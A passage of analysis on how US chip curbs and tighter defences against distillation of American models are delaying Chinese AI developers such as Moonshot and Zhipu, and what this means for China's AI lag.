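Companies vary widely around the average. DeepSeek, which trains mostly inside China, has less to lose than Moonshot, which prefers foreign providers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person who knows Moonshot's operations estimated that its next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, about a year after K3. The person also said capacity inside China could not make up for what the company would lose. Moonshot is now trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

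Meanwhile, American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. One source told The Business Times that better defences against distillation had partly caused the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model designed with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

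Zhipu responded to the delay by releasing GLM-5.4 in late November, building on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing compute with better engineering.

The lag will therefore probably grow in 2027. If more designs like Zhipu's succeed, it will probably grow by less than the loss of chips alone would suggest. A state programme could limit the damage by giving its share of domestic chips to the laboratories that lost the most abroad. Those laboratories would first have to rewrite much of their software for Huawei's chips, which could take up part of the time saved.

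How much the lag matters depends on whether Beijing wants to reach AGI first. If it is content to get there some months after the United States, it can keep letting American laboratories pay for the failed experiments, and a programme much smaller than OpenAI's might be enough, but only as long as American methods and models remain available to copy. A programme that tried to get there first would have to pay for its own failed experiments, with roughly a tenth of the compute available to American companies.
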